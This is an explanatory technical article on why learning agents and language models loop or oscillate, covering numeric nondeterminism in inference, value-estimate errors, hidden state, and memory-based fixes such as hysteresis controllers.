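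Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. The change slowed generation, and a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

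### From a rounding error to a different answer

Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at one point where two runs' answers to the same question diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

A lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.125 between the two scores. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so moving one score in that range to the next available number is enough to create or remove the lead.

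They ran each of four models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought before it answers. On a set of mathematics problems, its text varied between set-ups for more than 90% of them in bfloat16, but for only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

The same model's accuracy on 30 mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems, across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic both figures were zero. Answers from the models that do not write long chains of thought varied much less in length, by about 100 to 200 tokens.

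Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured the gaps directly. They ran the same models in bfloat16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, and looked for the first token that differed. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different texts for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

The most detailed results are for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its answers to 59 of 100 school mathematics problems differed between the two formats. In 30 of these, the top two scores were exactly equal in bfloat16 where the texts first differed, so the software's tie-breaking rule chose the token. In the other 29, the gap was at least 0.001.

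Gaps below 0.001 occurred at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a gap that small, a text of 256 tokens, the maximum in these tests, has a 92% chance of containing at least one. Not every such step causes a flip, because both formats can still produce the same token.

The gap between the top two tokens predicted the flips much better than the size of the error did. Just before the final scoring step, the two formats' internal calculations differed by about the same amount whether or not the answers later split. The average gap, however, was 0.04 where the answers split and 5.7 where they matched. A gap of 0.04 makes the top token 4% more likely than the runner-up, while a gap of 5.7 makes it about 300 times as likely.

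Du and colleagues used this to design a partial repair, which recomputed the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the gap fell below 0.001. This raised the share of identical TinyLlama answers from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing the final scores at every step was much slower and gave slightly less agreement, 60%, because it also changed some choices that had previously matched. The repair stopped helping when they processed eight or more requests at once. Running both versions entirely in 32-bit arithmetic made every answer identical.

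Different text often leads to the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs, only 26% were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same outcome when Du and colleagues ran them. The model's results were less stable on the 100 mathematics problems, where it solved 9 only in bfloat16 and 10 only in FP16. Despite these 19 changed results, its overall accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in FP16.

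One flip can change so much because the model's output becomes part of its input. Once it has written "New York City", everything that follows builds on those words. By contrast, when a memoryless agent in the corridor steps right from square a, its input contains only its new position, square b, and nothing in that input favours continuing right.

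## Why does an agent without memory go back and forth?

A memoryless agent goes back and forth when its preferred step on one square leads to a neighbouring square, and its preferred step there leads back. When it returns to the first square, it observes the same thing as before, so it makes the same choice.

If the policy is fixed and greedy and the world contains no chance events, the loop never ends, because the agent always responds to the same observation with the same action, and the same action from the same square always leads to the same next square. The corridor has 20 squares, so an agent that has not reached an end within 20 steps must have returned to a square it had already visited, and it will never reach an end.

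### The two-square loop

Small estimation errors can make the agent loop between squares a and b. If it underestimates left and overestimates right on a, each by slightly more than 0.0045, it steps right instead of left. Mirror-image errors on b send it back, and its return falls from 0.904 to 0.

The agent loops between a and b only if it makes both mistakes. If it is wrong only on a, it steps to b and reaches the right end one step late. Elsewhere in the corridor, one mistake is enough to cause a loop. For example, if the agent prefers right on the square to the left of a, it moves to a, where it correctly moves back left. The action gap on that square is twice as large as on a, so the errors there have to exceed 0.009.

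A simple pattern of errors can also make an agent loop. Some agents estimate the value of each square and move to the neighbour with the higher value. If such an agent overrates both middle squares by 0.0046 and underrates the squares on either side of them by the same amount, the middle squares get the higher estimates, and the agent moves back and forth between those two squares.

If only a and b have errors, an agent that starts on any other square still walks to an end. But errors of up to 0.01 could make the agent prefer to step towards the middle on all 20 squares, and it would then enter the loop wherever it started.

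### The most that small errors can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in value estimates could make an agent perform arbitrarily badly. They proved that if no estimate is off by more than ε, a greedy agent loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, an online chapter adapted from their paper, gives a compact proof. Take the state in which the agent loses most, and call that loss L. It has two parts:

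- The agent's chosen step may be worse than the best one, but by at most 2ε, because a larger gap would have survived the errors.
- The agent then stands in another state, where it loses at most L. That loss comes one step later, so it counts as at most γL.

So L is at most 2ε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

The agent's loss in the two-square loop equals the bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.00452, half the gap on the middle squares, the bound is 0.904, which is everything the agent could have earned. The agent loses the full gap, 0.00904, on every step around the loop, and the discounted sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … is 100, so its total loss is 0.904. A tighter bound of this kind would therefore require further assumptions about the task or the errors.

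The bound grows as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, errors of 0.0005 are enough to create the loop. Singh and Yee also warn about the opposite case, in which the loss is small but the agent fails completely. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth only 0.001, so an agent that loops forever loses almost nothing by this measure, though it never reaches the goal.

### Taking steps at random

Suppose instead that at each step the agent independently moves towards the nearer end with probability p and the other way otherwise. Let d(k) be the average number of steps it needs to get from k squares beyond the middle to k + 1.

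On a middle square, k is 0. A wrong step leads only to the other middle square, where the agent can try again, so d(0) = 1/p. Further out, a wrong step costs more, because the agent must first regain the square it lost and then try again:

d(k) = 1 + (1 − p) × (d(k−1) + d(k)), which gives d(k) = (1 + (1 − p) × d(k−1))/p.

The end is ten advances away from a, so the average journey is the sum of d(k) for k from 0 to 9.

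| Chance of stepping towards the nearer end | Average steps from square a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 110 |
| 0.4 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 million |

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step therefore takes 11 times as long as a committed one. It still collects 0.43 on average, nearly half the maximum of 0.904, while the looping agent collects nothing.

The times become very large when p is below one half because the agent then drifts back towards the middle. At p = 0.2, each square takes more than four times as long to gain as the one before it, so ten squares multiply the time by about a million.

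Fresh noise cannot push p below one half if the underlying scores are right. Softmax choice always makes the higher-scored step more likely, and so does adding random errors from the same distribution to both scores. The average journey therefore stays at or below 110 steps, however strong the noise is. For p to be 0.2, the scores must be wrong in the same direction visit after visit.

Such scores need not be very wrong. Suppose a softmax agent has a temperature of 0.01, and errors give the step towards the middle a lead of 0.0139 on every square. Errors of 0.017 in each score are enough to produce this lead, which makes p 0.2. The agent then takes 2.3 million steps on average to reach an end. Raising the temperature to 0.1 cuts this to about 190 steps, because the misleading scores then have less influence on the agent's choices, but that is still 19 times as many steps as necessary.

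### The same errors, fresh or fixed

The Gaussian errors used earlier have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each estimate. If they are redrawn at every step, as with sensor noise, an agent that starts from a reaches an end after 12.4 steps on average, even though it steps the wrong way on about a quarter of its visits to the middle squares.

If the errors are fixed in the network's weights, the chance that any given square is wrong is the same, but the outcome is much worse. A greedy agent that starts on square a reaches an end only if it meets no square that sends it back. This would happen with about 40% of networks, and with the rest the agent would loop forever.

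The 60% figure is probably too high for a real network, because it is based on independent errors on neighbouring squares. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its errors on neighbouring squares are likely to be similar too. If it overrated "right" by the same amount on every square, the error would only move the line between "go left" and "go right", and no loop would form.

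Experiments with language models provide evidence on the difference between fresh noise and fixed errors. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models to search a star-shaped map. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one. In the training examples, the walker picks a branch at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal is not there.

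A model that learned these examples perfectly would give each branch a probability of 20%. The trained models were off by only about five percentage points, but under greedy choice that was enough to send them down the same branches repeatedly. They visited their favourite branch almost 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. When the models drew their choices at random, they found it about 99% of the time, in about as many steps as a perfect learner would have needed.

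These models can read everything they have written, so they have a memory of which branches they have already tried, but nothing in their training examples taught them to use it. The top-rated branch stayed the same between consecutive visits to the junction 80% of the time. When Pipis and colleagues changed the examples so that the walker slightly favoured untried branches, the greedy model never repeated a branch and always found the goal.

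A second version of the task produced a loop much like the two-square one. The walker in the examples knows the way, and at every point it moves towards the goal with a probability of 70% and goes back to the start with a probability of 30%. The model could not learn which branch was correct, so a memoryless learner should spread the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14% and making going back, at 30%, the most likely single action. Under greedy choice, the trained models often bounced between the start and the junction, and they found the goal in only 5% of cases, compared with 20% for a random guess.

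Randomness helped less in this version. Pipis and colleagues added some wrong turns to the examples so that the model could learn to try other branches. At a temperature of 1, the model found the goal 72% of the time and took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. They conclude that a higher temperature is a reasonable fix when errors are small and a stopgap when they are large, which agrees with the corridor calculation.

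Pipis and colleagues also found loops in full-sized reasoning models. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. On competition mathematics problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute most of the difference to errors in learning. Both models looped less at higher temperatures. It is harder to tell which mechanism causes the loops in these models, because their "actions" are steps of reasoning that researchers cannot easily list and compare.

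### Why exact values do not produce loops

A greedy agent with exact values never enters the two-square loop, because it never moves to a square of lower value. In the corridor, each correct step takes it to a square worth about 1% more, so returning to an earlier square would require a step down in value.

The best step does change direction between a and b, but this is harmless because it leads the agent outwards from both squares. The loop occurs only if the best step from each square leads towards the other.

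This argument depends on discounting or some other penalty for each step. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that without discounting (γ = 1), a wrong action can have exactly the same value as the right one, provided the agent corrects the mistake later. Every step in the corridor is then worth exactly 1, so an agent with perfect values could shuttle between a and b forever if its tie-breaking rule chose those moves. The argument also assumes that rewards come only at the end. A robot that earns a reward at each of two charging points might be right to travel between them.

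When an agent keeps revisiting the same states in a discounted task with a single final reward, either its value estimates are wrong or it cannot tell some states apart.

### Unfamiliar states and states that look alike

Value estimates are most likely to be wrong in states the agent rarely or never met in training. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) describes an agent trained on only ten levels of a dungeon game. On a new level, it chose to move left from its first position with 85% probability and later got stuck in a passage. It scored 0.6 on average. An agent trained on 40 levels, with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting, scored 503.9 on the same level.

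Other errors arise because different states produce the same observation. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) lists common causes, such as noisy sensors, blocked views and cameras that show only what is in front of the agent.

In the corridor, this can create a loop. Call the square to the right of b square c, and suppose that a and c look identical. The agent must take the same step on both, but the correct step is left on a and right on c. If it learns to go left, it steps from c back to b, then correctly steps right to c again. Whether it learns to go left depends on how often it visited each square in training. If it averages the true values over its visits, it will prefer left once it has visited square a just over twice as often as square c, because the gap between the values of left and right is about twice as large on c as on a. More training will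 not remove this error, because the average is the best estimate the agent can form from what it sees.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out how much hidden state can cost. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a reward R and moves the agent to the second state, while B costs R and leaves it where it is. In the second state, the actions swap roles. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

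| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the true state | 100 |
| Always takes the same action, at best | −98 |
| Chooses A or B at random with equal chances | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, at worst | 98 |

Among memoryless policies, the random one is far better than either deterministic one. Alternating actions is better still, so a good agent in this example should go back and forth between the two states, but it has to remember which action comes next. All these differences grow in proportion to R, so an agent that fails to distinguish just two states can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

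Singh and colleagues also showed that standard learning methods can settle on the wrong values here. These methods update an observation's value from the value of the next observation. If two observations both lead to a third that covers two different states, the methods give the first two the same value, even if one always leads to a large reward and the other does not.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. It adds that memoryless policies can still do fairly well in many tasks with hidden state. The practical reason to try them, according to Williams and Singh in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, is that methods that use memory to work out the hidden state notoriously require a lot of computation.

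### When the agent sees everything but has learned too little

An agent can face hidden state even when its observation contains everything it needs. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. The map always shows the right place, and in training the robot learns to read every map perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, but its training gave it no reason to.

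Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a small picture of an item of clothing and has to name it, choosing from ten labels. If it guesses wrong, it loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. It either named the item at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. This repetition is a loop with a single state, since a wrong guess leaves the picture unchanged.

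Two simple changes to the agent improved its results on new pictures. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. The original agent and both variants did equally well on the training pictures, so nothing in training favoured the variants that could recover from a mistake. Rahme (2022) points out in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that even an agent that guesses completely at random will eventually find the right label.

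Suppose an agent that cannot remember its guesses thinks a picture is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. If it guesses the correct label with probability π each time, it makes 1/π − 1 wrong guesses on average before getting it right. Ghosh and colleagues show that the average over both possibilities is smallest when the agent guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being correct. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%.

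This gives 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities, 90% and 10%, gives 1. Always guessing "shirt" gives 2 with the limit of 20 guesses, and the average is infinite without the limit. An agent that remembers its first guess averages only 0.1 wrong guesses.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues generalize this with what they call an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent does not see the full state. "Epistemic" means that part of the state is hidden because the agent's knowledge is limited.

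After limited training, many worlds are still consistent with what the agent has experienced. In the guessing game, each world is a different rule for labelling pictures. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in one of these worlds, chosen at random, with more likely worlds chosen more often. The agent does not know which world it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are right, an agent's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real test.

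The results on hidden state therefore also apply to fully visible tasks. In a new situation, the best policy generally uses memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which world the agent is in. If the agent has no memory, the best policy generally chooses actions with some randomness.

Sometimes a memoryless agent does best by doing nothing. In another of their examples, two worlds are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first world and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third, "stay", earns 0. Either gamble loses 0.5 per step on average, so a memoryless agent should always stay, even though staying isn't the best action in either world. An agent with memory can try one gamble, see the result, and take the right action from then on. At γ = 0.99, its total discounted reward averages 98.5.

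It also matters where the agent is random. Ghosh and colleagues use a branching tree in which the agent turns left or right at each level. The goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, with equal chances, and an agent that misses it goes back to the top. With ten levels and γ = 0.99, their formulas give:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always takes the same route, at best | 0.45 |
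| Tosses a coin at every level | 0.01 |
| Tosses a coin at the top, then keeps to that side with a 10% chance of error at each level | 0.65 |
| Tosses a coin at the top, then keeps to that side without error | 0.83 |
| Remembers, and tries the other side after a miss | 0.86 |

An agent that always takes the same route will repeat it forever, even if the route is wrong. Choosing at random at the first decision nearly makes up for having no memory, but randomness in later decisions mostly ruins attempts that would have succeeded. Raising the softmax temperature everywhere has this drawback because it adds randomness even where the best action is clear.

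### Using disagreement to decide when to be random

Ghosh and colleagues' training method, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), is meant to make the agent act randomly where it is uncertain. It trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random selection of the training levels. The combined policy takes each action's highest probability among the four and rescales these values to add up to 1. A penalty during training limits how far the four drift from the combined policy.

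If one of two policies chooses left 90% of the time and the other chooses right 90% of the time, the combined policy chooses each half the time. If both choose left 90% of the time, so does the combined policy. The agent therefore needs no memory to be decisive where its policies agree and random where they disagree.

Procgen is a set of video games with automatically generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, further training made PPO worse on new levels, until it scored lower than the untrained network it had started from. This didn't happen with LEEP. Using several policies explains only part of LEEP's advantage, since an ensemble without the penalty scored higher than PPO but lower than LEEP.

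These results fit the theory, but Ghosh and colleagues reported scores and did not count how often agents went back and forth, so some of LEEP's advantage may come from better choices in general rather than fewer loops.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, improved on LEEP by changing what the agent does when the members of its ensemble disagree. Random steps make slow progress, as the 110-step journey in the corridor shows. Their method, ExpGen, trains a separate policy, with memory, to visit as many places as possible. When the ensemble disagrees, this policy takes over until the agent reaches a place where the ensemble agrees. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes after training on 200, compared with 66% for the best earlier method.

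Exploring carried over to new mazes much better than seeking the goal did. The exploration policy did only 1.7% worse on new mazes than on its training mazes, while an agent trained to reach the goal did 38.8% worse. Memory alone was not enough for an agent to do well on new mazes. Zisselman and colleagues gave one agent a memory but hid the walls and the goal from it. It solved 85% of its training mazes, but on new ones it did about as well as moving at random. They had expected such an agent to use its memory to recognise which training maze it was in.

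In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a navigation policy without memory ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes, even after varied training, because it could not commit to long detours. Adding a memory layer raised the success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points across environments.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, apply the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn only from recorded data. Their simplest example has two slot machines. The data show that the first pays out half the time and include nothing about the second. A cautious agent, penalized for uncertainty, plays the first machine forever. An agent with memory, trained on many plausible versions of the second machine, tries it briefly and then commits to whichever machine seems better. This agent loses a little if the second machine is worse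 and gains much more if it is better. On 33 standard datasets, mostly simulated robot control, the full method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They imagine a problem with four equally likely answers and a model that finds out whether each attempt is right. A policy that always gives the same answer succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that rules out failed answers always succeeds. Ghosh and colleagues' tree suggests that a random policy with unlimited attempts would also succeed eventually, but more slowly. Zhang and colleagues used their reasoning to build a training method that teaches a model to switch strategy when the results contradict its expectations. On mathematics problems, it gave more accurate answers than standard reinforcement learning while using up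 to 50% fewer tokens.

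## How can small sensor noise hold an agent between two good routes?

When an agent can pass an obstacle on either side, there is a line in front of the obstacle where the agent's choice changes from left to right. If sensor errors keep making the agent appear to be on the wrong side of that line, every move takes it back towards the line, and it makes no progress along either route. This resembles the two-square loop, except that the errors are in the agent's measured position instead of its value estimates.

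Sensor errors that alternate in step with the agent's moves can hold it between the two routes indefinitely, while under random errors it usually gets away after a few decisions. Even without noise, a smooth network can fail where the routes are equally good, by steering straight ahead.

### A point on a circle and a vehicle on a road

De Priester and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two small simulated tasks. In the first, the agent moves a point around a circle of radius 1 to a target, at up to one radian per second in either direction. Its reward is higher the closer the point is to the target. When the point is directly opposite the target, both routes are equally long. An agent trained with PPO learned, roughly, to go clockwise from one half of the circle and counterclockwise from the other.

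They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured position and simulated four seconds from each of three starting points. From 144 and 198 degrees round the circle, the agent took the shorter way to the target. From 180 degrees, directly opposite the target, the agent was still near its starting point after four seconds, although it could have reached the target in 3.1 seconds at full speed.

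In the second task, a vehicle drives forward at a constant speed of 1 and cannot brake. It chooses among five sideways speeds, from −1 to 1, to steer around an obstacle and reach a target behind it. The researchers trained this agent with DQN and added noise of 0.1 to its measured sideways position. It passed the obstacle safely when it started 0.15 to the left or right of the centre line, but it crashed when it started on the line. If the vehicle is slightly left of the line but the sensor places it on the right, it steers right, and the opposite error then makes it steer back left. Meanwhile it keeps moving forward and reaches the obstacle before it has moved far enough to either side. Lamport's discussion of bounded-time choice describes a similar failure, in which a car is heading for a tree.

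The paper supports each result with three plotted trajectories. These show that the failure can happen, but the paper doesn't report success rates, which would indicate how often it does.

### Two overlapping regions

The repair, Hysteresis-Based RL (HyRL), gives the agent a single bit of memory. On the circle it works like this:

1. Train an agent as usual, and find the critical points, where two starts a tiny distance apart lead in opposite directions. Here that is the far point.
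2. Split the circle at that point, then extend each half across the split by running the agent's policy backwards in time for half a second. The clockwise region now covers 0 to 203 degrees, and the counterclockwise region 157 to 360.
3. Train a separate policy for each region. The original network can serve as the starting point, so this costs no more than the first round of training.
4. Store a variable, q, that records which policy is active, and change it only when the measured position leaves that policy's region.

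If the point is at 180 degrees and the clockwise policy is active, the agent goes clockwise. An error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, is far too small to make the point appear beyond 203 degrees, so the policy stays active and the point moves further from that edge. Neither policy has to learn an abrupt change of direction, which is hard for a network with a smooth output.

De Priester and colleagues tested HyRL from five starting points in each task, with both initial values of q, and tested the original agent under the same noise. HyRL reached the target from the starting points where PPO had got stuck and DQN had crashed. This evidence also comes from a handful of simulated trajectories.

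They ask for an overlap wider than the expected noise. If errors can go either way, a worst-case guarantee needs an overlap more than twice as wide as the largest error. The circle's overlap is about eight times the noise, which is ample. For the vehicle, the noise is 0.1, and the trajectories show only that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide. If it is exactly 0.11 wide, a vehicle in the middle is 0.055 from each edge, and errors of 0.1, first to one side and then to the other, would change q at every reading.

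### Why a smooth rule must fail somewhere

No continuous, memoryless rule can bring an agent to the target from every point on the circle. Near the target, the agent has to move clockwise on one side and counterclockwise on the other. Its velocity must therefore change direction somewhere along the long way round between those two sides. Because the rule is continuous, the velocity is zero at some point on that route, and an agent that starts there never moves.

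The output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously with its input. A PPO agent that always takes the average of its action distribution therefore has at least one point between the two routes where that average is zero and the agent stands still. Training can make the change of direction around this point steeper, but cannot remove the point.

An obstacle has the same effect. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a motionless cat on the other side of an obstacle. As the dog's starting position varies, its decision must jump somewhere from "go left" to "go right". More generally, a theorem of Milnor's implies that the set of starting positions from which a smooth rule leads stably to a single target cannot have a hole in it. The floor around an obstacle has a hole, so no smooth rule can lead stably to the target from every point on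 it.

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result for agents that must reach a goal area within a time limit without hitting an obstacle. If agents start in a ring around the obstacle and all follow the same continuous rule, the ring can stretch and bend like an elastic band, but it can't break. The whole ring could end up inside a goal area on one side only by passing through the obstacle, so at least one agent must collide or arrive late.

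If every agent starts on the same side of the obstacle, a continuous rule can be safe, but only by sending them all around it the same way, so some take a longer route than necessary.

A discontinuous rule, such as a greedy choice between "left" and "right", can avoid having a point where the agent stands still, but it is vulnerable near the line where the choice switches. Sontag calls such rules "fussy". If measurement errors consistently place the agent on the wrong side of this line, it may chatter, meaning it switches rapidly back and forth around the line.

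Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, proved that arbitrarily small errors can keep an agent near the line. For any limit ε and any start within ε of the line, some sequence of errors smaller than ε keeps the agent within ε of the line, either forever or until it leaves the region under study. In front of an obstacle, that region can be the area from which a vehicle will crash unless it gets out. The proof covers memoryless rules, including discontinuous ones. Sontag (1999), in *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors*, also notes that some systems have no memoryless rule that withstands small measurement errors.

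### Does arbitrarily small noise suffice?

De Priester and colleagues write that the vehicle can fail under arbitrarily small noise. The theorem implies this only if the agent reacts instantly and the noise is chosen to suit its position. In one of their simulations, Sanfelice and colleagues generated the noise with a second controller designed to keep the vehicle at the point where it would get stuck.

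Real agents read their sensors at intervals, so noise must reach a minimum size to keep them near the line. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions per second and moves away from the line at a speed of 1, so each step is 0.05 long. To stay near the line, it has to alternate between two points one step apart, on opposite sides. At least one of these points is 0.025 or more from the line, so errors smaller than 0.025 cannot turn the agent back every time.

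In general, noise can hold the agent only if its largest error exceeds

½ × speed × time between decisions.

This limit falls to zero as the agent decides more often, which is why the noise can be "arbitrarily small". Sontag proves a similar but more general result, in which the error an agent can tolerate is proportional to the shortest time between its readings. He describes the aim as sampling "just right", often enough to keep control but not so often that errors cause chattering. With errors of up to 0.1 and a speed of 1, the agent would be safe if it kept to each decision for 0.2 seconds. By then it has moved far enough that no error can make it mistake which side it is on.

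The pattern of the errors matters as much as their size. The table gives the average number of decisions the same agent takes to move from the line to a distance equal to the largest error. Beyond that distance, its sensor always puts it on the correct side.

| Errors in successive readings | Largest error 0.1 | Largest error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 2 | 6 |
| Independent and uniformly random | 2.7 | 11.3 |
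| Alternating left and right | never | never |

A constant error shifts the line between the two routes, but the agent still commits to one side. With random errors, once the agent has taken a step, the sensor reading is on the correct side of the line more often than the wrong one, and this advantage grows as the agent moves away. Random errors of up to 0.1 would keep it near the line for a second only about once in a million attempts. With alternating errors, however, the agent steps right, then left, then right again, and stays near the line.

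A sensor reading can place the agent on the wrong side of the line only when the agent is within ε of it, so larger errors widen the zone where this can happen. The time needed to leave this zone depends on ε relative to the agent's speed. With random errors of up to 0.3, doubling the speed cuts the average time from 11.3 decisions to 4.6. An alternating error of 0.1 can trap an agent that starts anywhere in a strip 0.15 wide, and an alternating error of 0.3 widens the strip to 0.55.

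Random noise therefore usually causes only a short delay. This hardly matters for the point on the circle, but even half a second can be too long for a vehicle that cannot brake if the obstacle is close. These figures assume that the agent moves at full speed on both sides of the line. An agent with a smooth policy moves more slowly near its standstill point, so it can take longer to leave.

### Steering between left and right

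A network can also fail by averaging two good actions. Suppose half the drivers in a set of recordings steer left round an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), all from the same position. If a network outputs a single steering value a and training minimizes its squared error, the average error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

This is smallest at a = 0, so the network learns to drive straight at the obstacle, which none of the drivers did. Zou and colleagues note that researchers already knew of this problem in agents that learn from recordings of several experts. Many assumed that an agent learning from its own experience would avoid it by discovering that driving straight ahead earns little reward.

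But even if such an agent learns to steer left from the left of the road and right from the right, a continuous output has to pass through "straight ahead" somewhere in between. Zou and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive round a stationary obstacle. Cars trained with two standard continuous-policy methods, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and a variant called DSAC, went straight on near the centre of the road. In another task, the car had to accelerate to pass ahead of a vehicle approaching from the left or brake to let it through. Near the point where the better choice changed, the continuous policies again produced an action between the two.

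Ordinary testing can easily miss this failure. DSAC earned high rewards and appeared to meet the safety limits when the researchers tested it from a limited number of random starts. The starts that led to a violation lay in a strip less than a centimetre across. If the strip were one centimetre wide on a three-metre road, 100 random starts would all miss it 72% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also tested a real mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when starting from either side but hit it when starting from the centre.

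Their remedy, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), has the network output several candidate actions, each with a weight, and the agent takes the one with the highest weight. As the car's starting position moves across the centre of the road, the weights change smoothly, but the steering jumps from left to right when a different candidate has the highest weight. With MUPO, the real robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

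This removes the averaging, but the agent still has no memory. Its steering now changes abruptly at a line, and by Sanfelice and colleagues' theorem, suitably chosen sensor errors can make it chatter there. HyRL deals with both problems because each of its policies learns only one route and the stored variable keeps the agent from switching between policies.

### Tests on larger controllers

De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) extended HyRL to a vehicle that must get past many obstacles. Their method, *MultiHyRL*, stores two variables, one for the side on which to pass and one for the obstacle the vehicle is currently avoiding. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel overhead image of its surroundings, along with its distance and direction to the target. The researchers trained it with one obstacle and tested it with eight and with ten.

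Even without noise, an ordinary PPO agent got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting points, as expected from the argument about continuous rules. It got stuck from many more when there was noise in its measured position, orientation or both. MultiHyRL reached the target from every starting point in all four noise settings, though without noise its path was usually slightly longer than PPO's.

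The noise in these tests changed sign at every decision, 20 times a second, the same pattern that the table shows holding the agent forever. The paper presents this noise as an attack on the vehicle's sensors, so the results are evidence about deliberate interference more than about everyday sensor error. The controller is larger than the earlier ones but still small, with 32 units in each hidden layer, and the obstacles are far enough apart that it never detects two at once.

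De Priester, Bell and colleagues argue that training an agent on noisy or hostile inputs, a common way to make it more robust, cannot solve the problem if its policy has no memory. Their theorems support this for worst-case noise. Such training could still help by making the agent leave the line faster or approach obstacles from further to one side.

An agent can also chatter between whole policies. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, De Priester and Sanfelice (2025) placed targets at −1 and 1 on a line and gave the agent one policy for each. Every 0.05 seconds, the agent chose the policy with the higher learned value estimate. Without noise, it reached a target from every starting point they tried. With an alternating error of 0.3, it hovered near the midpoint when it started there.

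The policies in this example draw the agent towards the midpoint, because each one moves the agent faster the further it is from that policy's target. At 0.2, the policy for the right-hand target moves the agent right at a speed of 0.8, and the other moves it left at 1.2. If each policy acts for the same amount of time, the agent therefore moves closer to 0. The preferred policy also changes near −1.6 and 1.6, but both policies move the agent in the same direction there, so switching does no harm.

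Building HyRL's overlapping regions requires knowing where the line is. De Priester and Sanfelice's method instead predicts how the agent's position will change and makes the agent keep its current policy for a minimum time. The agent switches only when the method predicts that another policy will be significantly better. They prove that, under certain conditions, this prevents chattering for errors up to some limit.

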